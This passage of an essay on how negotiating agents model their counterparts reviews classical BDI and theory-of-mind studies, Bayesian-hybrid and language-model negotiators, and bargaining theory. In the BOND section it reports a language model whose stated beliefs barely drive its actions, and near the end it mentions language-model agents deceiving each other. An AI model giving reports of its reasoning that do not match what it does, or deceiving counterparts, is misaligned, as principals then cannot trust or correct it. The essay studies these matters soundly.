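The merchant also forms beliefs about the shop. Researchers use orders of theory of mind to describe how far an agent reasons about the other side's thinking. A zero-order agent predicts behaviour without considering what the other side thinks or wants. It might learn that merchants usually accept €920. A first-order agent attributes beliefs and goals to the merchant, such as wanting to clear its warehouse. A second-order agent also considers what the merchant believes about the shop. If the shop has asked twice about fast delivery, the merchant may conclude that the shop is desperate, so a second-order agent might stop asking.

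*Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) tests whether the extra reasoning helps by simulating Colored Trails, a bargaining game on a board of 25 coloured tiles. Each of two players starts at the centre with four coloured chips and tries to reach a goal tile that only that player knows. Every step uses up a chip of the matching colour, so players often need each other's chips. They take turns proposing trades until one accepts or withdraws.

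The zero-order agent in this study learns from how often partners have accepted each kind of offer. If they accepted 220 of its last 250 offers to give two chips for one, it expects the next such offer to succeed with probability 0.88. When a partner proposes a trade, the first-order agent puts itself in the partner's place, checks which of the twelve possible goal tiles would make that trade worthwhile, and rules out the rest. The second-order agent knows that its partner can infer its goal from its offers in the same way. In one example, it can choose between an offer that would rule out five possible goals and one that would rule out only two, depending on whether it wants its partner to know what it needs.

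Two zero-order agents could do well together, but each gained by adjusting more slowly to the other's replies, and if neither adjusted at all, they reached no deals. A first-order agent prevented this breakdown by looking for trades its partner would want. It was better off than with no deal, but it made most of the sacrifices needed to reach one, and its zero-order partner took the larger share.

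Second-order agents usually did better than first-order partners. Against zero-order partners they did no better than first-order agents did, because a zero-order partner has no beliefs about the agent's goals to influence. Two second-order agents split the gains fairly evenly. But the best joint score in the study came from two zero-order agents that both happened to adjust at a moderate speed, so more sophisticated reasoning did not always raise the joint score.

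An agent can also go wrong by assuming that its partner is like itself. When a stubborn first-order agent had to make the first offer to a zero-order partner, it often quit without making one. It assumed the partner was as stubborn as it was and concluded that bargaining wasn't worthwhile.

De Weerd and colleagues then had 27 students play 24 games each against the programs, with a 500-point bonus for reaching the goal tile. The students scored 60 points more than the zero-order agents, 50 points less than the first-order agents, and about the same as the second-order agents. First-order reasoning therefore worked better against people than it had against simple programs. Games with second-order agents also tended to end closer to Pareto-efficient deals. The students' offers in those games looked more like second-order reasoning, although nobody had told them that their opponents differed.

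Theory of mind looked more valuable in a later study, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), in which two players made simultaneous offers to a third, who could accept only one. When the same board and goals came up every time, a zero-order agent gained 14.8 points on average against a zero-order rival, and a first-order agent gained 16.8. When the board, chips and goals changed every game, the zero-order agent gained nothing and the first-order agent gained 22.0. Second- and third-order reasoning brought some further advantage, but fourth-order reasoning brought no clear gain.

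A large contract that a company signs once a decade looks more like the changing game. The shop has little history with the merchant, so it can't rely on frequencies and has to reason about what the merchant wants. However, the score of zero overstates the advantage of this reasoning, because part of the gap comes from the zero-order agent's weak method of learning. In the later study, that agent learned separately for each board, and with 5²⁵ possible boards it almost never saw one twice. In the earlier study, it had grouped offers by the number of chips changing hands, which worked acceptably on new boards.

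Better reasoning by the bidders did not always increase their gains. With the board and goals fixed, moving both bidders from zero-order to second-order reasoning slightly lowered their own average gains, from 15.0 points to 14.4, and raised the third player's from 21.4 to 28.1. Two suppliers that each anticipate the other's bid may therefore give the customer a better deal.

None of these agents uses a language model. Their beliefs are explicit numbers that a fixed rule turns into offers, so the findings apply most directly to classical BDI agents with the same kind of counterpart model. Nobody can simply set the order of theory of mind in a language-model agent, and the agent may reason about the counterpart's beliefs in one message and ignore them in the next.

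### Drawing probabilities from conversation

Classical agents have trouble with ordinary speech. A designer can estimate how often a tough merchant makes a small concession, but can't list every sentence that might hint at an interest in fast delivery. Language models are much better at interpreting sentences. Cui and Lin (2026) combined the two approaches in a system called BOND, described in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*.

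Cui and Lin used the same collection of camping conversations as Chan and colleagues. Each conversation is about three packages each of food, water and firewood. A camper privately values the items at 5, 4 and 3 points a package, in some order, so there are only six possible priority orderings. BOND's main version, which Cui and Lin call the teacher, is a hybrid agent that works in four steps.

1. A small language model reads the conversation so far and scores how well it fits each of the six orderings.
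2. An explicit rule multiplies those scores by the previous probabilities and rescales them, as in the steel example, to give a posterior.
3. A planner lists every way of dividing the packages and scores each one using the posterior.
4. The agent accepts, rejects, makes an offer, walks away or just keeps talking.

The planner scores a division *d* as

score(*d*) = *U*self(*d*) + *λ* × E[*U*other(*d*)]

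Here *U*self is the agent's own points, E[*U*other] is the counterpart's expected points under the agent's posterior, and *λ* is the weight on the counterpart's points. In the main tests, *λ* was 1.

Suppose the agent values a package of food at 5 points, water at 4 and firewood at 3. It believes with probability 0.8 that the counterpart ranks firewood first, food second and water last, and with probability 0.2 that the counterpart ranks food first, firewood second and water last. It therefore expects a package of firewood to be worth 4.8 points to the counterpart, food 4.2 and water 3. The top-scoring division gives each item to whoever values it more, so the agent keeps all the food and water and hands over the firewood. The agent gets 27 points, and the counterpart can expect 14.4.

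This division is efficient but lopsided, and the counterpart might well refuse it. Like Cao and Kiang's design, the formula leaves out the chance of refusal. The result also depends heavily on *λ*. When Cui and Lin set it to 2 for campers classed as cooperative, the planner gave everything away. With values of 0.2 and 0.6, it claimed about 35 of a possible 36 points for itself, while the people in the recordings had averaged 18. The designer would still have to choose *λ* even with a perfect model of the counterpart.

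Cui and Lin also trained a second language model to imitate the teacher. This student outputs its six probabilities, then its decision, any proposed division and its message. It has no separate updating rule or planner, so it is a language-model agent that states its beliefs.

### How good were the beliefs?

Cui and Lin tested both versions on 150 conversations that they had kept out of training, with 1,054 turns in all. At each turn, they compared the agent's six probabilities with the counterpart's true ordering using the Brier score:

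Brier score = ((*p*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*p*₆ − *y*₆)²) / 6

Each *p* is the probability the agent gives to one ordering, and *y* is 1 for the true ordering and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0. An agent that gives 0.5 to the true ordering and 0.1 to each alternative scores 0.05. An agent that is certain of a wrong ordering scores 0.333.

| System | Kind of agent | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
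| Teacher | Hybrid | 0.085 |
| Student | Language-model agent that states its beliefs | 0.114 |
| Equal probability for all six orderings | None | 0.139 |
| Larger model with a structured prompt | Language-model agent | 0.194 |

The teacher clearly learned something, though less than the ranking may suggest. An agent would also score 0.085 by always giving the true ordering a probability of about 0.35 and spreading the rest evenly. The student's top choice was right 52 per cent of the time, well above the 17 per cent expected by chance, but its average confidence was about 73 per cent. A principal who relied on that confidence would trust the student too much.

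The larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, scored worse than a guess that gives every possibility equal probability. This was partly because of how Cui and Lin obtained its probabilities. It did not supply any, so they asked it five times at each turn and used each answer's share of the five as its probability. Five identical wrong answers therefore counted as complete certainty. The model matched people's decisions to accept or reject better than the student model did. Today's leading models are far stronger, so its score is weak evidence about how well they would judge a counterpart.

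One of the supporting tests weakens the case for the Bayesian part of the design. Cui and Lin tried the textbook method, which updates the probabilities by scoring only the newest remark, as in the steel example. At every setting, this did worse than giving every possibility the same probability. The successful version rereads the whole conversation at each turn, so the language model combines most of the evidence itself. Taken literally, the updating rule also counts early remarks repeatedly, because it multiplies the previous result by a new score that covers the full conversation. An auditor can still check the six probabilities that the explicit step produces, but they aren't calculated from independent pieces of evidence.

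Another test replaced the posterior with equal probabilities before planning. The planner then matched people's decisions to accept slightly better than the teacher had, and its proposed divisions resembled people's almost as closely as the teacher's had. The beliefs may still have been useful, since the people in the recordings may have bargained badly. All these tests also used recorded conversations, in which the agent's choice at one turn had no effect on the next, so they can't show whether better beliefs would have earned more points in a live negotiation.

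### Did the student act on its beliefs?

Because the student writes down its beliefs, Cui and Lin could separate errors in those beliefs from errors in acting on them. For 181 turns that involved a decision, they checked whether the student's favoured ordering was correct. They then fed its stated probabilities into the planner and checked whether the student had done what the planner recommended.

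| | Action matched the planner | Action differed from the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Belief correct | 49 | 67 |
| Belief wrong | 27 | 38 |

The student did not follow the planner's advice on 58 per cent of these turns, whether its belief was right or wrong. In one conversation, it correctly inferred that its counterpart wanted water most, then firewood, then food, but still rejected a deal that both the planner and the person in the recording would have accepted.

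A mismatch might only mean that the student had found a better way to use its beliefs than the planner's. Cui and Lin therefore ran a more direct test by changing the stated belief before the student chose its action. When they replaced the student's six probabilities with complete certainty in the correct ordering, its decision or proposed division changed on only 1.5 per cent of turns. When they inserted certainty in a badly wrong ordering, it changed on 1.8 per cent. Among the turns that changed after the correction, agreement with the person in the recording improved in 5 and worsened in 11.

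Those percentages cover all 1,054 turns, many of which involved no decision to change. But 1.8 per cent is about 19 turns. Even if all 19 were among the 181 turns that involved decisions, the false belief would have altered only about one decision in ten.

This experiment bears directly on the dispute over language models' "beliefs", though it covers only one small model. The student learned to report a belief and to choose an action, but it mostly did not use the report to make the choice. A version trained to act without stating beliefs performed slightly better. The student may still rely on some internal estimate of what its counterpart wants. If so, the written probabilities are not a dependable record of that estimate, and correcting them does not correct the agent. *Mind or Message?* (2026) studies the same question by pairing each negotiation with counterfactual probes of the agent's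 model of its partner.

### The informed seller

A further question is whether an agent in a live negotiation gains anything from knowing what the other side wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language-model agents haggling over a car. The buyer and seller had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty, colour and trade-in value. Each had private, randomly drawn weights for these terms. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, a model from 2025.

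In some negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues also gave an agent a ranked list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. They instructed the agent to use the list for its own benefit by demanding something in return for whatever the other side needed most. They ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions and rescaled each side's utility so that 0 is its walk-away point and 1 is its best possible deal.

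| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Impasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average utility rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. These averages appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If each impasse counts as 0, having the list lowered the seller's average from about 0.39 to 0.31 and barely changed the buyer's.

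The exact size of the seller's loss is uncertain. The fall of 0.044 is less than twice its margin of statistical error. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 2025 model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer again gained 0.070, but the seller lost only 0.016 and impasses did not increase. The informed seller gained no advantage with either model.

The agents had not misunderstood the list. Both models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract beliefs from it. By the middle of the negotiation, informed agents identified the other side's main priorities with an accuracy above roughly 0.7. This is a modest result because the answers were in their instructions, but it rules out that the agents had overlooked them.

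The agents used their beliefs about each other poorly. Sellers seem to have treated the buyer's priorities as things to concede. They tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, without gaining much for themselves in the same offer. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead. Final prices also followed the first price mentioned much more closely than they followed how much either side cared about price.

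The instructions may have contributed, since they told both agents that making a deal was important and that any deal above the reservation value was better than none. The experiment doesn't show how the agents would have behaved if a principal had written tougher instructions.

Cosentino and colleagues tried one remedy, a template that made agents name something to concede, something to demand in return and a package combining the two before each offer. Among informed agents, impasses rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals were no closer to Pareto-efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was sensible by itself, but the seller's cancelled the increase the buyer had asked for. The template didn't clearly help DeepSeek-R1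 either.

Without the template, two informed agents reached deals that were closer to Pareto-efficient than those between two uninformed agents. The agents used what they knew to find better deals overall, but the side that knew more did not use it to secure a larger share.

### When the belief drives the offer

In the steel example, raising the probability of "tough" from 0.50 to 0.78 changes the offer from €890 to €920, because the formula for the offer includes that probability. The design of a classical BDI agent built this way ensures that its beliefs affect its choices. An auditor can change one number, run the formula again and see what the agent would have done. This holds only for beliefs that are included in the formula.

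A language-model agent gives no such guarantee. It may state a belief that has little influence on its offer, as BOND's student did, or respond to an accurate belief by conceding too much, as the car sellers did. The first fault makes the agent's explanation unreliable, and the second makes the agent a poor negotiator even when its explanation is accurate. A principal who reads "the merchant is desperate to sell" in the agent's notes can't assume that the agent will bargain accordingly.

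Cui and Lin suggest passing the student's stated probabilities to an explicit planner before it acts, which would make it a hybrid like the teacher. Its decisions would then depend on its stated beliefs, including any mistakes in them. The student's favoured ordering was wrong on 65 of the 181 decision turns. On one of those turns, the student confused the counterpart's interest in water with its interest in firewood, but still accepted a deal that the person in the recording also accepted. A planner using the student's stated belief would have rejected that deal.

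## What happens when those beliefs are wrong?

A negotiator can be wrong about its counterpart without being misled. If it misjudges the counterpart's reservation value, it asks for too much or gives too much away. If it misjudges what the counterpart cares about, it misses trades that would help both sides. It can also start with correct beliefs and keep to its plan after the facts have changed. A counterpart can cause any of these errors on purpose, but honest mistakes do damage too, and they are hard to spot afterwards because a negotiation can fail without any mistake or end in a signed contract despite a large one.

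### Misjudging the reservation value

The cost of this error is easiest to calculate when a buyer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The following example is an original illustration, not a published result. A buyer values a good at 100. It believes that the seller's cost is uniform on 0 to 80, meaning that every cost in that range is equally likely. The seller accepts any price that covers its cost, so an offer of *p* succeeds with probability *p*/80, and the buyer's average gain is

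(100 − *p*) × *p* / 80

A higher offer makes a deal more likely but leaves the buyer less to gain from it. The best offer is 50, which gives the buyer a 62.5 per cent chance of a deal and an average gain of 31.25.

If the seller's cost is really uniform on 40 to 100, an offer of 50 succeeds only when the cost is between 40 and 50. That happens about 17 per cent of the time, so the buyer's average gain falls to 8.33. A buyer with the correct belief would have offered 70, with a 50 per cent chance of a deal and an average gain of 15.

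A buyer makes the opposite error if it offers 70 when the cost is really uniform on 0 to 80. It gets a deal 87.5 per cent of the time but gains only 30 from each.

| Buyer's belief about cost | True range of cost | Offer | Chance of a deal | Average gain | Gain from the best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 80 | 0 to 80 | 50 | 62.5% | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| 0 to 80 | 40 to 100 | 50 | 17% | 8.33 | 15 |
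| 40 to 100 | 40 to 100 | 70 | 50% | 15 | 15 |
| 40 to 100 | 0 to 80 | 70 | 87.5% | 26.25 | 31.25 |

Optimism about the seller's cost loses the buyer 6.67 on average and pessimism loses it 5, but optimism is not the worse mistake in every case. If the true range were 0 to 40, every seller would accept 40, and the buyer would gain 60 each time. A buyer that still believed the range was 0 to 80 would offer 50 and pay 10 more than necessary on every deal. A buyer that believed the range was 0 to 40 when it was really 0 to 80 would offer 40 and lose only 1.25 on average. A designer therefore can't protect an agent from bad beliefs just by making it more generous or more stubborn.

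The arithmetic applies to a classical BDI agent or a hybrid whose decision rule uses the belief. A language-model agent may adjust its offer less than its belief warrants, or hardly at all, as Cui and Lin's student model did. In either case, the buyer pays no more than 100 if it enforces its own reservation value. Language-model agents do not always enforce it, though *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain contracts, found that more capable models avoid loss-making deals more reliably.

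### Errors that survive the negotiation

Over several rounds of offers, a negotiator can discover that it was wrong, but it is more likely to discover some errors than others. Suppose the steel merchant would go down to €880 a tonne. If the shop's agent believes the merchant would accept €860, it offers that and raises its estimate when the merchant refuses. If it believes the merchant's minimum is €920, it offers €920, the merchant accepts, and the agent sees no evidence that its belief was false.

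*Claiming a large slice of a small pie* reports three studies in which Larrick and Wu found this pattern in people. Negotiators consistently underestimated the range of prices both sides would accept, and so overestimated their own share of the gains. People whose first estimate fell outside the range revised it after meeting strong evidence against it. Those whose estimate fell inside tended to bargain in line with it, which made it self-fulfilling.

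This process can bias a group even if its initial estimates are right on average. Say the merchant's minimum is €880, but half the buyers think it is €860 and half think it is €900. After bargaining, the first half has raised its estimate to about €880 and the second half still believes €900, so the average estimate has risen to about €890. In the Program on Negotiation's *Did You Really Get a Great Deal?*, Larrick and Wu point out that negotiators who always think they captured most of the gains will rarely examine their skills. But they add that a long-term relationship may thrive if both parties believe they did well.

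An agent that learns from its own deals can keep a wrong belief about the lowest price a merchant will accept. An accepted offer of €920 shows only that the merchant's minimum was €920 or less. If the agent stores €920 as its estimate of the minimum, it will offer €920 again next year. Even an agent that applies Bayes' rule correctly will not learn how much lower the merchant would have gone unless it sometimes offers less and risks a refusal.

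### An impasse without a mistake

In the single-offer example, even the buyer with the correct belief, which offers 70, fails to make a deal half the time. The buyer accepts this risk because a higher offer would give away too much to sellers with low costs. Yet some price would have suited both sides, because the seller's cost is never above the buyer's value of 100. If the seller knew that value and set the price instead, it could ask for just under 100, and practically every deal would go through. When both sides have private information, there may be no such solution.

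Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when one seller has one indivisible object and one buyer wants it, no procedure can ensure that the two self-interested parties trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The result holds when each party knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as a random draw, independent of its own, from a known range. Any value in that range is possible, and the two ranges overlap. Both parties care only about their average gain in money, either can stay out if it expects to lose, and nobody outside contributes money.

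The result covers every possible set of bargaining rules, including alternating offers, sealed bids and mediation. Myerson and Satterthwaite used the revelation principle to avoid examining these one by one. For any procedure in which each party's strategy is its best response to the other's, a coordinator could ask both parties for their true values in confidence and play those strategies for them, with the same outcome. If a party could gain by lying to the coordinator, its original strategy would not have been its best response. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to study procedures in which neither party can gain by lying.

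A merchant asked for its lowest price has a reason to exaggerate unless its answer has no effect on what it receives. One way to remove that reason is to charge the shop the merchant's stated minimum and pay the merchant the shop's stated maximum. If the merchant's minimum is €880 and the shop's maximum is €960, the shop pays €880, the merchant receives €960, and someone else has to supply the €80 difference. A smaller subsidy is sometimes enough, but Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that every efficient arrangement needs one.

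They also worked out how much trade is possible without one when all values in the same range are equally likely. Suppose the shop's and the merchant's reservation values can each lie anywhere between €860 and €980. Even the best procedure completes only the deals in which the shop's value exceeds the merchant's by at least a quarter of the range, or €30. The two parties can achieve this by naming their prices at the same moment and trading at the midpoint if the shop's is higher.

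To get a better deal, the shop bids below its reservation value and the merchant asks for more than its own. A shop with a reservation value of €960 bids about €937. A merchant with a reservation value of €880 asks for about €903, and they trade at €920. A merchant with a reservation value of €940 asks for about €943, so there is no deal, although any price between €940 and €960 would have suited both. On these assumptions, the procedure completes only 56 per cent of the worthwhile deals. It still achieves 84 per cent of the possible gains, because the deals it misses are the ones with least to gain.

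Neither party in the failed sale held a false belief. Each knew the range of the other's possible values and responded sensibly. A principal therefore can't conclude from an impasse in the log that the agent misjudged its counterpart. The principal would do better to ask whether the offer was reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

The theorem has limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only when the values are 1 and 3, and a fixed price of 2 secures it. This works because the values in between are impossible. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that the impossibility also depends on how the parties value money. Efficient trade can become possible if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if gaining or losing money sufficiently changes what the object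 is worth to them. This matters for high-stakes deals, because a shop that one contract could ruin is unlikely to care only about the average outcome. A draft of the paper also describes earlier work in which trade approaches efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

The theorem is about parties that skilfully pursue their own interests, whatever kind of agent represents them. A language-model agent that revealed its reservation value when asked might close some deals that better bargainers would lose, but its principal would get a worse price.

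### Misjudging what the counterpart wants

An agent can also misjudge which issues matter most to the other side. Classical programs that infer this from offers have to make assumptions about how the counterpart behaves. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues list several in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, including that the counterpart's first offer is its favourite and that it offers the values it prefers more often than others. A merchant whose order form fills in "three weeks" by default breaks the second assumption. A program would conclude that the merchant prefers to deliver in three weeks, when nobody there has considered it.

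Baarslag and colleagues warn that if an agent's model of its opponent keeps leading it to make offers the opponent dislikes, the agent may do better with no model. In both 2010 and 2011, the three best programs in an international negotiation contest did not model their opponents, but beat programs that did. Poor models may be only part of the reason, because modeling also took time that a program could have spent exploring offers.

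A language-model agent can look for its counterpart's priorities in the messages it receives. *Mind or Message?*, from September 2026, tested how well this works in 160 negotiations over job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues with five possible outcomes each, for 3,125 possible deals. Each side had a private table dividing 100 points among the issues. Both sides cared equally about one issue but wanted opposite outcomes, and another issue mattered little to either. They valued two others differently, so both could gain by trading one for the other. On the fifth issue, both wanted the same outcome.

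Wrong beliefs can make an agent miss even an outcome that both sides want. The machine shop might want small weekly deliveries because it has little storage, and the merchant might want them because it has only one lorry. If the shop's agent assumes that their interests conflict, it may offer to take one large monthly delivery in exchange for a lower price. The merchant may agree, leaving both with a schedule that neither wanted.

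The researchers had set the preferences themselves, so they could score every deal exactly. Agents from two families of language model alternated sides. The researchers told the agents to be truthful about their priorities in half the negotiations and let them misrepresent those priorities in the other half. The agents reached a deal in 154 of the 160 negotiations, after about six turns on average, but only one of those deals was Pareto-efficient. The average deal lost 20.5 per cent of the value available to the two sides together. Dishonesty was not the main reason, since the loss was 19.5 per cent when agents had to be truthful and 21.6 per cent when they didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

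For comparison, the researchers calculated the average result of picking a deal at random from all those that both sides would accept.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best outcome missed on the shared interest | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The agents clearly beat the random baseline only on joint value, by 3.7 percentage points when each deal is compared with the baseline for its own scenario. The baseline has an advantage because drawing from the acceptable deals requires knowing both sides' reservation values, which were hidden from the agents. Even so, the agents did no better than chance at securing something that both of them wanted. Human negotiators showed the same weakness in research by Thompson and Hrebec, cited in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026),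 routinely failing to notice possible joint gains. *Mind or Message?* had no human negotiators, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better on these cases.

### What the agents believed

After each negotiation, the researchers gave a language model the transcript and asked it to describe the partner from each side's point of view. It identified the partner's top priority 51.2 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for a random guess. It recognised the shared interest in 36.9 per cent of cases. Its estimates of the partner's reservation value were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale.

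In that last error, the model seems to have thought that partners were harder to satisfy than they were, which is the error Larrick and Wu found in people. When the researchers described the partner as senior without changing the transcript, the estimated reservation value rose by 1.10 points and the error rose by 1.09. The error could grow by almost as much as the estimate only if nearly all the estimates were already too high.

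The researchers then tested for projection, the habit of assuming that others want what you want. They had the model read the transcript as an outsider with its own table of points, which matched the partner's hidden preferences in one version and was the inverse of them in another. The evidence about the partner was identical in both versions, so a reader that relied on it would have given the same answers. Instead, the model identified the partner's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time with the matching table and 51.6 per cent with the inverse one.

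With its table unchanged, the outside reader was right 53.8 per cent of the time. Projection thus helped a good deal when the reader resembled the partner, while an inverse table did little further harm. The ordinary reader's own priorities may already have misled it, because the two sides had different top priorities in every scenario. A designer who tests an agent only against counterparts with similar preferences will overestimate how well it understands them. The tone of the partner's messages mattered less than the reader's own stake. The model was right 5.3 percentage points more often when the researchers rewrote the messages in an assertive tone than when they used an accommodating one.

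The model's confidence was almost useless as a warning. It averaged 0.537 when the model had identified the other side's top priority correctly and 0.520 when it had not, and it always stayed between 0.35 and 0.65. A principal might want the agent to ask for help whenever it is unsure about the other side, but no confidence threshold would separate the correct judgments from the wrong ones.

The study also asked the model what the partner believed about the side it represented. Its answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5 per cent of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. The researchers infer that the agents follow the conversation much better than they grasp the preferences behind it. That is plausible, but the 72.5 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the same language model answered all 2,880 sets of questions, supplying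 both the partner's belief and the prediction of that belief. Some of the agreement may come from one model interpreting the same transcript the same way twice.

This design also means the 51.2 per cent measures one model's reading of finished transcripts. The negotiating agents may have formed other beliefs during the talks, or acted on something they would not have reported. The scenarios were artificial and regular, with no outside offers that changed midway and no relationship to preserve.

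The link between poor beliefs and poor deals is also weak. The researchers split the negotiations into halves by how accurate the model's beliefs about its partners were. The more accurate half lost 20.0 per cent of the joint value, and the less accurate half lost 21.3 per cent. The more accurate half secured the shared interest in 26.7 per cent of deals, compared with 18.8 per cent in the other half. Since the researchers measured accuracy only afterwards, they couldn't say whether better beliefs had caused the better results. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, accurate beliefs did not reliably help the side that held them.

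### Correcting the belief

A better way to measure the harm from a wrong belief is to replace it with a correct one and run the same negotiation again. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *TERMS-Bench* with language-model agents that haggled over a price with a simulated counterpart. The researchers had programmed the counterpart's reservation value, urgency and stance, which could be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Thirteen agents each took part in 1,800 negotiations and reported their beliefs about the counterpart as they went.

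For every leading model, the average error in its beliefs stayed level or grew over ten rounds, mainly because the models misjudged the counterpart's stance. More accurate beliefs did not guarantee better prices. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the thirteen models but ranked ninth in the share of the gains it captured.

Zhang and colleagues then gave some agents the exact posterior in each round, meaning the correct probabilities given the evidence so far. In a further test, they told the agents the counterpart's actual reservation value, urgency and stance. They measured how far each kind of help closed the gap between an agent's usual results and those of a strategy calculated with full knowledge of how the simulator worked. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 18 per cent of the gap with the correct probabilities and another 53 per cent with the actual facts. Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1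 per cent with the probabilities, but with the facts it closed the rest and slightly outperformed the calculated strategy, which was an approximation. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, still had 98 per cent of its gap left after being told the facts.

False beliefs hurt the stronger agents, but correcting their probabilities helped little because they could use facts much better than probabilities.

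All thirteen agents also captured less of the gains when the counterpart's messages reflected its true stance than when the messages revealed little. According to Zhang and colleagues, friendly messages led the agents to concede too much, and messages that applied pressure made them behave erratically. Stronger models have appeared since this test, so the exact figures may be out of date.

### Keeping an intention after its grounds have gone

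A correct belief can also become false later. Suppose that on Monday the shop's agent decides to hold out for €900 a tonne because it correctly believes the merchant wants to empty a warehouse before the quarter ends. On Wednesday, another customer buys most of the stock. The merchant is no longer in a hurry, but the agent may keep holding out until the shop runs short of steel.

Correcting a wrong belief may not be enough to change what the agent does. In AgentSpeak, the program checks a plan's condition when it selects the plan, but not again while carrying it out. The agent could correctly record that the warehouse is half empty and still continue with a plan that only made sense while it was full. The programmer has to write the code that makes the plan respond to the new belief. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* notes that researchers have given this problem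 less attention than belief revision.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) reports the best-known experiments on how often a classical agent should reconsider its plans. The experiments used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. An agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes, and planning a route takes time. A bold agent finished its current plan before considering another, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity.

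Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still sound. When it changed quickly, cautious agents did better, because bold ones kept heading for holes that no longer existed. Kinny and Georgeff also found that bold agents that reconsidered their plans after particular events, such as the disappearance of their target hole, did better than agents that ignored such events.

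Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan. It can't know that in advance, but it can compare the rough cost of a review with the cost of acting on an outdated belief. Suppose a review of the steel negotiation costs the shop €20 in staff time, and acting on an outdated view of the merchant would cost €400. A review in each round pays for itself if the chance that the merchant's position has shifted since the last one is above 5 per cent. If the outdated view would cost €40,000, the threshold falls to 0.05 per cent. A review is therefore easier to justify when the stakes are high, especially just before a binding acceptance.

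Tileworld leaves out one important drawback of caution, which is that a merchant notices when an agent changes its mind. If the shop revises its demands after every message, the merchant may conclude that the shop's "final" offers are not final and wait for a better one. A one-day pause in the merchant's replies could mean that another buyer has appeared or that the sales clerk is ill, and a cautious agent may react the same way to both.

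A more selective approach is to attach a reason to each intention and reconsider when the reason fails. Cohen and Levesque (1990) formalized this in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*. An agent can hold a goal relative to some condition, and may drop the goal if it comes to believe the condition no longer holds. For the steel buyer, "hold out for €900" would depend on "the merchant needs to empty the warehouse". The buyer would reconsider the plan after learning of the other customer, but not after a slow reply.

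The rule works only if the agent has recorded the right reasons, and some of them may have nothing to do with the merchant. The shop's mandate to pay up to €960 a tonne depends on what steel costs elsewhere. If a rival merchant cuts its price to €930, the agent can still follow its mandate and pay €950, leaving the shop €20 a tonne worse off than if it had bought from the rival.

Language-model agents look cautious by comparison because they normally receive the whole conversation at each turn, but they may still fail to act on new evidence. In *TERMS-Bench*, the agents' beliefs did not even become more accurate over successive rounds.

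## Can a counterpart plant false beliefs?

A steel merchant can try to change the beliefs of the shop's agent by conceding in small steps to look tougher than it is, or by saying that its costs are high. Designers of classical BDI negotiators have long wanted agents to be able to change each other's beliefs, because two agents that correct each other can find deals they would otherwise miss. But an agent that accepts corrections can also accept lies. In experiments published in 2026, language-model agents often misled each other, although this did not reliably get them a better price.

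### Negotiating by argument

In *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, Parsons, Sierra and Jennings (1998) designed classical BDI agents that give reasons for their offers. One agent makes a proposal, and the other can accept it, withdraw, make a counter-proposal or send a critique explaining what is wrong with it. Either agent can attach an explanation to anything it sends. The proposer learns little from a bare refusal, but it can use an explanation such as "I don't need Y but I do need Z" to decide what to offer next.

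In this design, an argument consists of a conclusion and its grounds. The grounds list every step of the reasoning, including the beliefs and intentions the agent started from and the rules it applied to them. Parsons and colleagues included the rules because another agent may reason differently and so be unable to reconstruct the argument from its premises.

An agent can attack an argument by rebutting its conclusion or undercutting one of its steps. Suppose the shop's agent argues that the merchant should deliver on Friday because its lorry passes the shop that day anyway. The merchant might rebut this argument because it intends to keep Friday's lorry for another customer, or undercut it because the lorry now takes another route. An agent accepts an argument that it can neither rebut nor undercut. If it objects to a consistent argument, the two agents look for another way to meet the same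 aim.

Parsons and colleagues worked through a case with two home-improvement agents. Agent A wants to hang a picture. It has a hammer, a screw and a screwdriver, but no nail. Agent B wants to hang a mirror and has a nail, which it needs for the only method it knows.

1. A works out that it needs a nail, believes that B has one, and asks for it, sending its full reasoning.
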